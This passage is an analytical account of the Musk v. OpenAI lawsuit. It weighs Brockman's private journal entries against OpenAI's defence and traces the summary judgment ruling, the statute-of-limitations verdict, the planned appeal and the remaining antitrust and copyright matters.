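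Musk's lawyers quoted that conclusion as proof that his co-founders "secretly had other plans". "Plans" is too strong, because Brockman went on to write that it was unclear how they would get there. Elsewhere in the entry he ranked three options: a b-corp with suitable control, a well-funded nonprofit, and quitting to start something new. But the same text is awkward for Altman, because he was ready to give up the nonprofit if Brockman and Sutskever wanted to, less than seven weeks after telling Musk he was enthusiastic about it.

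In the next part of the entry, the source of the lawyers' best-known quotation, Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers introduced the quotation by saying Brockman was worried about "concealing their plans from Musk".

In the fuller version, Brockman then immediately drafts what they should say to Musk, "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". He was therefore rejecting a statement he thought might prove false and looking for one that would not. OpenAI says the commitment was Musk's list of October terms, which the two men turned down because they did not want to accept it and then create a for-profit without his approval. On this reading, which is a natural one, "a lie" describes something Brockman had decided not to say.

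The context does much less to soften another sentence in the entry. Brockman predicted "a very nasty fight" if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit, and wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit "just without him". Musk's lawyers left out those last three words, which help both sides. They suggest that Musk already knew his co-founders liked the idea of a for-profit, as OpenAI says, but may not have known that Brockman wanted to build one without him. A few lines earlier Brockman had written that "the true answer is that we want him out".

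OpenAI's defence is weakest on this point. It says the preference for a b-corp was "not a secret" and that Brockman and Sutskever shared it with Musk and his key staff. The July emails and the September negotiations support that claim for a b-corp that included Musk, but OpenAI's post has no message telling him that Brockman and Sutskever might want one without him. OpenAI also says it "privately" considered removing him from the board.

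OpenAI's longer excerpt also omits a sentence that Gonzalez Rogers quoted from the same entry. It records that Brockman and Sutskever told Musk at the meeting that they "wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". OpenAI's version has an ellipsis before Brockman's account of Musk's response. The statement was true, since they did then try to raise donations, but it left out their preference for a b-corp and their wish to have Musk gone.

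After the meeting Brockman was more cheerful. Musk had doubted that anyone would give OpenAI $10 billion but was "super supportive" of them trying. Brockman then wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting to a b-corp without him, and that this would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Brockman was giving a reason not to convert, though Musk's lawyers presented the line as an admission of guilt. OpenAI says Brockman and Sutskever kept Musk on the board partly because they thought removing him would be wrong.

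Within days, in notes headed "our plan", Brockman wrote that "making the billions" would be nice and that "maybe we should flip to a for profit". This entry is better evidence for Musk's theory than the more famous line about a lie, because it shows Brockman again considering a conversion, though not deciding on one, soon after he and Sutskever had told Musk they would raise money for the nonprofit. OpenAI did not address the entry in its January post.

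On 31 January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", a line that Gonzalez Rogers counted among the assurances. He also reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments", and said Altman was working on a new fundraising structure. Musk had just rejected a proposed sale of digital tokens that he had supported earlier that month. OpenAI says the sale would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. By then, Musk had good reason to expect that OpenAI might take investors' money. He testified in his deposition that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", but also that his co-founders had reassured him.

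### The billion-dollar entry

Brockman's question to himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", became the most repeated line from the notes. Before it, he calls the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asks whether Musk is the "glorious leader" he would choose. He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

Published accounts disagree about the date of the entry, which affects its meaning. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, placed it days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers dated it to September 2017, while a courtroom report by Bay City News put it in August. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) gave 21 August 2018, but Musk had left the board by then, so the year is probably a misprint for 2017. When he wrote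 the entry, Brockman was still deciding whether to accept Musk's terms, which Musk withdrew on 20 September, so it almost certainly came before the assurances. It therefore shows what Brockman wanted during the negotiations, but not that he was going back on a promise he had just made.

At Brockman's deposition, Musk's lawyers asked him about the entry and his conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". Gonzalez Rogers cited those pages of the transcript in her order but did not describe his explanations. He explained himself to the jury on 4 May 2026, when Molo questioned him.

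Brockman testified that he had been at "a fork in the road" and could either accept Musk's terms or reject them, in which case Musk would start a competitor. Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* quoted him saying that if he could reach a billion dollars, "I wouldn't care about A vs. B." He said he had really been asking which choice would make him happy to go to work.

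Molo then asked about Brockman's stake in OpenAI, which Brockman valued at almost $30 billion. He had received it for free when OpenAI created its for-profit arm. He had also promised the nonprofit $100,000 at the start but never gave it. Molo asked several times why he had not donated the $29 billion above his original target. Brockman answered that he and his colleagues had built OpenAI with "blood, sweat and tears" after Musk left, and Gonzalez Rogers remarked that he "hasn't really answered the question". Brockman eventually conceded that he had not given the money back.

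Brockman denied being "morally bankrupt" and said his financial interests still came second to the mission, according to WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. He pointed out that his stake was worth far less than the nonprofit's, which OpenAI valued at about $200 billion that day.

Brockman's explanation only partly fits what he wrote. He had listed "the economics" as one of two things he would lose by accepting Musk's terms, so money was part of his reasoning. But he and Sutskever had admitted this to Musk in "Honest Thoughts", and wanting to be rich does not prove that he lied about the nonprofit. Molo's stronger argument was that Brockman had a duty to act for the nonprofit while he stood to gain enormously from its for-profit arm.

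Molo also asked about a $10 million stake in Altman's family office that OpenAI had given Brockman as part of his initial pay. Brockman said Musk did not learn of the stake immediately, but that he and Altman disclosed it when Musk asked in 2017.

When OpenAI's lawyer asked Brockman whom he had written the journal for, he said "Myself". He called its exposure "very painful" but said he was not ashamed of anything in it. His notes are good evidence of what he was thinking because he did not expect anyone else to read them, but that also meant he had no need to separate passing thoughts from decisions.

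### What Musk and Microsoft knew later

The records from after Musk's departure show that he received several warnings about the for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, but did not see some of its most important terms. Most of the records in the table come from the summary judgment order. OpenAI published the December 2018 email.

| Date | Record | What Musk knew |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Altman tells Microsoft about a planned commercial venture in AI hardware | No indication that he knew |
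| 31 August 2018 | Draft terms for OpenAI LP | Altman sent them; Musk did not reply |
| 17 December 2018 | Altman's email about moving OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft | Musk replied, "Sounds good" |
| 6 March 2019 | Draft announcement of OpenAI LP | Altman sent it; on 11 March Musk asked him to make clear that he had no financial interest in it |
| 2019 | The size of the profit cap and the transfer of the nonprofit's assets | No evidence that Altman told him |
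| February 2022 | Altman shares a restructuring plan with Microsoft | No indication that he knew |

In March 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, reacted to Altman's hardware plan by wondering whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew about it. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could become "a closed, for profit thing". Scott's message shows that an informed outsider saw the conflict Musk later sued over. It does not show that OpenAI hid the for-profit from Musk, because Scott was only asking whether donors knew, and Altman sent Musk the draft terms five months later.

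Musk has a better complaint about what those drafts left out. Altman wrote to him in March 2019 that investors knew "they should never expect a profit". A witness testifying on OpenAI's behalf later put the cap on profits at "north of $250 billion", which OpenAI LP had to reach before the nonprofit received its share of what remained. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the for-profit. Someone reading only Altman's message would not have guessed either fact.

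Microsoft's executives were thinking about Musk's view by October 2020. Notes of one of their meetings contain the phrase "we are effectively owning", which Gonzalez Rogers took to refer to OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said they needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". Musk had already written publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

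One aim of the 2022 plan was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", meaning the legal risk of a charity serving private interests. Altman was therefore discussing an end to the nonprofit's control with OpenAI's largest investor 21 months before the nonprofit's board fired him. OpenAI did not carry out that part of the plan. It says the nonprofit still controls the company after the October 2025 restructuring.

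## How was the material used in filings, in public and at trial, and what did it achieve?

Toberoff made his first big request to the court before discovery had begun, when Musk and Zilis moved for an injunction in November 2024. He limited the motion to claims that he said "the public record alone" could support, and he cited the founders' emails through Musk's amended complaint. Musk did not need discovery to get the most important emails because he had received or written them himself. They were Altman's 2015 promise to him that the nonprofit would own the technology it developed, and his own ultimatum of September 2017.

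Toberoff's own declaration supplied mostly press reports, interviews and company web pages, many of them to support his antitrust arguments. In one interview, four days after Altman's firing, Nadella said Microsoft would never again "get surprised like this". Toberoff argued that Microsoft had forced the directors who fired Altman to reinstate him and resign, but he had no internal OpenAI records of those events to cite.

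He also told the court that Altman and Brockman had answered the ultimatum with a "firm commitment" to the nonprofit, and that Musk had then given at least $10,275,000 more. But Altman had expressed only enthusiasm, so Musk's lawyers still needed evidence of what the two men privately intended.

### The evidence at summary judgment

Musk's lawyers already had Brockman's notes, internal Microsoft messages and deposition transcripts when OpenAI asked for summary judgment in October 2025, and they relied on them to oppose the motion. Toberoff does not seem to have introduced these exhibits himself, because Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited them from declarations by Walter Hawes and Alexandra Eynon.

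Thousands of pages of the record became public in January 2026, but some remained sealed. Gonzalez Rogers granted the parties' joint sealing request, noting that much of the information was irrelevant to the motions. She said she would reconsider sealing for any document that became a trial exhibit.

At a hearing on 7 January, the judge indicated that OpenAI would probably lose its motion for summary judgment. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reported her view that a jury had to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not convert. She issued the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* on 15 January.

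OpenAI first argued that Musk had no right to enforce a charitable trust, because he was only a donor and had given through intermediaries. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed on both points. She relied on a California case in which a donor paid for a professorship at UCLA's medical school and sued when the university did not fill it on the agreed terms. OpenAI's best precedent concerned a man who sued his donor-advised fund over its fees, whereas Musk was suing the charity that received his money, over the conditions he said he had attached to it.

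OpenAI also argued that Musk had made a general gift, which does not create a trust. Musk answered that he had given on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source, meaning it would publish its technology for others to use. Gonzalez Rogers found a genuine dispute about this, citing Musk's own deposition. Discovery from OpenAI's files helped Musk little here, since the main evidence of his conditions was his own testimony.

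Brockman's notes mattered most to the fraud claim. OpenAI argued that the founders' assurances were not statements of fact and that Musk had not relied on them. Under California law, however, someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it misrepresents their intention, which counts as a fact. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" Musk about the nonprofit.

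The judge did not decide between Musk's reading of the notes and OpenAI's, in which Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break. A judge deciding a summary judgment motion must read the evidence in favour of the side opposing it, so she had to ask only whether a reasonable jury could accept Musk's reading. On reliance, OpenAI pointed to Musk's testimony that he had suspected a swindle in 2017. She answered that suspicion was not knowledge, and that he had kept giving money until September 2020.

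Musk's lawyers had fought hard for records about Altman's firing, but Gonzalez Rogers did not mention the firing in the order. The claims survived on evidence about 2017 and about the for-profit company OpenAI built later.

### Microsoft

Two of the three claims against Microsoft failed. Musk's lawyers conceded that the claim for interfering with a contract had ended when he dropped his contract claim against OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the unjust enrichment claim because Musk had not shown that Microsoft received anything directly from him.

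The remaining claim was that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of fiduciary duty, which means knowingly helping someone violate a duty of loyalty. Musk had to show that Microsoft actually knew of the breach. Microsoft replied that no witness had described anyone telling it about duties to Musk. OpenAI had also stated in each investment agreement that the deal broke no obligation to anyone else.

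Gonzalez Rogers thought this evidence contradicted Musk's case but did not defeat it. She cited Scott's 2018 message about donors, the notes of Microsoft's October 2020 meeting and the 2022 plan to remove the nonprofit from control. Musk needed the discovery material because he had no other way to learn what Microsoft's executives were thinking. But it was circumstantial, and at trial Nadella testified that Musk had never told him the investments violated any commitment.

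### The deadline

The statute of limitations already seriously threatened Musk's case in January. He had three years to sue for fraud and two for unjust enrichment. The shorter period applied to the unjust enrichment claim because his lawyers had conceded at the hearing that it rested on an implied agreement and not on fraud.

Under the discovery rule, which is unrelated to the exchange of evidence, the time limit for suing starts when a plaintiff learns of the wrong or has reason to learn of it. Musk said he did not understand what OpenAI was doing until 2023, when it announced a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. OpenAI said he knew by 2017, or by 2019 at the latest. Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question for trial.

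Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and had told him little. He called its public disclosures "bare bones" and its cap on investors' profits "illusory", and the gaps in what Altman had told him gave him some basis for this.

OpenAI's account was simpler and came mostly from messages Musk had sent or received, including the drafts about the for-profit that Altman sent him in 2018 and 2019. Microsoft's first investment was also public by July 2019.

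The most damaging evidence against Musk was probably his public comments from September 2020. Responding to a report that Microsoft had exclusively licensed OpenAI's GPT-3 model, he wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. These comments are close to the complaints he made in court four years later, and they make it hard to believe that he had no reason to investigate until 2023.

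### The trial and the verdict

Musk withdrew the fraud claims just before trial, which greatly reduced the legal importance of Brockman's notes. He could win on charitable trust or unjust enrichment without proving that anyone had lied, so the notes now served mainly to show motive and damage Brockman's credibility.

The testimony about Altman's firing had a similar use. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), published a week before the verdict, found no "smoking-gun document" at the trial. Gonzalez Rogers had said the case, like many, would depend on "who the jurors are going to believe". The accounts of Sutskever, Murati and McCauley gave jurors reasons to doubt Altman but had little bearing on what Musk knew before he sued.

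The nine jurors reached a unanimous verdict on 18 May 2026 after about two hours. They answered only the questions about the statute of limitations and never reached the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder (2026), which published part of the verdict form. The American Bazaar gave a different cut-off date for each of the three counts:

| Cut-off date | Claim it fits | How the date follows |
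|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2021 | Breach of charitable trust | Three years before Musk sued |
| 5 August 2022 | Unjust enrichment | Two years before Musk sued |
| 14 November 2021 | Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft | Three years before Musk added Microsoft to the suit |

The Ringer (2026) swapped the periods for the first two claims. The error makes little difference because Musk's comments about Microsoft came eleven months before the earliest of the three dates. He probably would have lost even without the concession that shortened the unjust enrichment deadline.

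The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". This was consistent with her January ruling, because at that stage she had to give Musk the benefit of every reasonable doubt, but after three weeks of testimony she could weigh the evidence herself.

Strong evidence of what Brockman intended could not make Musk's claim timely, because the deadline depended on what Musk knew. He had never seen Brockman's notes, but he did not need them to know that OpenAI had created a for-profit company and taken Microsoft's money. The time limit can start running before a plaintiff has proof, so a plaintiff with good reason to suspect a wrong is expected to sue in time and then use discovery to find it. Musk's lawyers used discovery this way, but they had filed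 the suit several years too late.

Evidence of deception could have helped Musk if it showed that OpenAI had hidden the basic facts from him. His best evidence of that was the undisclosed profit cap and the transfer of assets. But these were details of a for-profit company he already knew about, and the jury evidently did not think they excused his delay in suing.

Musk lost his chance to have the court remove Altman from OpenAI's board and undo the company's for-profit structure, as he had asked. He also lost a financial claim that The Decoder put at $134 billion and The Daily Wire put at $150 billion. In April he had asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

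### What Toberoff said in public

Toberoff spoke publicly at most of the turning points in the case but said little about particular documents. In February 2025, when the judge asked about a missing contract, he answered that the donations were "built on trust." On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control, and later that day Toberoff said the suit would continue. He also vowed to fight the restructuring.

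Toberoff came closest to describing the evidence in January 2026, when he told the press that OpenAI's leaders had given "knowingly false assurances". Judge Gonzalez Rogers had said only that a jury could read Brockman's notes that way.

After the verdict, Toberoff gave reporters a one-word reaction, "Appeal." He added, "This war is not over," The Daily Wire reported. Askhoma's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* quoted him comparing the defeat to the Siege of Charleston and the Battle of Bunker Hill, both of which the Americans lost before winning the Revolutionary War.

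In his most substantial comment, reported in Inshorts' *Musk lawyer says ruling sets a 'new formula for Silicon Valley'*, he warned that the precedent could let start-ups begin as nonprofits and later form for-profit companies to raise money and enrich their executives. The verdict protects such start-ups less than he suggested, because the jury did not approve OpenAI's conversion and a donor who sued in time could still bring the same claim. Such a donor would also be helped by Gonzalez Rogers's January ruling, which held that giving through a donor-advised fund does not remove the right to sue.

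Musk himself attacked the verdict on X, writing that the judge and jury had ruled only on a "calendar technicality" and that the only question was "WHEN" Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity. He was right that nobody had decided the underlying dispute, but his own messages had hurt him most on the question of timing. Molo, who had argued most of the case in court, told the judge, "Our intention is to appeal."

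OpenAI accused Musk's side of quoting Brockman's notes selectively. It also filed a counterclaim against Musk over what it called a "years-long harassment campaign", which Gonzalez Rogers allowed to proceed, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI's Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*.

### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. No appeal brief or ruling appears to have been public as of early December 2026.

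Musk would face a difficult appeal because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and both the jury and the judge found that he had sued too late. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicted that the appeals court would consider only a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed. A win on that point might get Musk another hearing, but it would not establish that OpenAI broke a charitable trust.

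The same article argued that the case showed how hard it is to rely on private individuals to police nonprofits. California's attorney general can enforce charitable trusts, but he declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025. The claim therefore depended on a single donor, Musk, and on when he had learned of the problem.

Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims continued in the trial court. Gonzalez Rogers had left them for a later phase when she split the case in two in April 2025. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported on 1 July that she had appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the remaining claims. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported later that month that Musk had won an order that could lead to a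 hearing for the antitrust claims.

Those claims are based on the arguments that opened Toberoff's 2024 motion, in which he alleged that OpenAI had told investors in its October 2024 funding round not to back competitors such as xAI, and that Microsoft and OpenAI had illegally shared directors. Most of these events are recent, so the deadline should be less of an obstacle. Proving harm to competition may be harder. MLex noted that witnesses had spent much of the trial describing fierce competition in AI, and that Gonzalez Rogers had also remarked on it.

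### The copyright cases

Copyright plaintiffs suing OpenAI, who had no stake in Musk's dispute, also won access to Brockman's journal in March 2026 and to deposition transcripts from Musk's case in May. Musk's lawyers had already done the expensive work of finding the journal and questioning the witnesses. The copyright plaintiffs still have to prove infringement, which a journal entry about the nonprofit does not do, but they can search the material for evidence on their own claims. The verdict against Musk does not stop them from using it.
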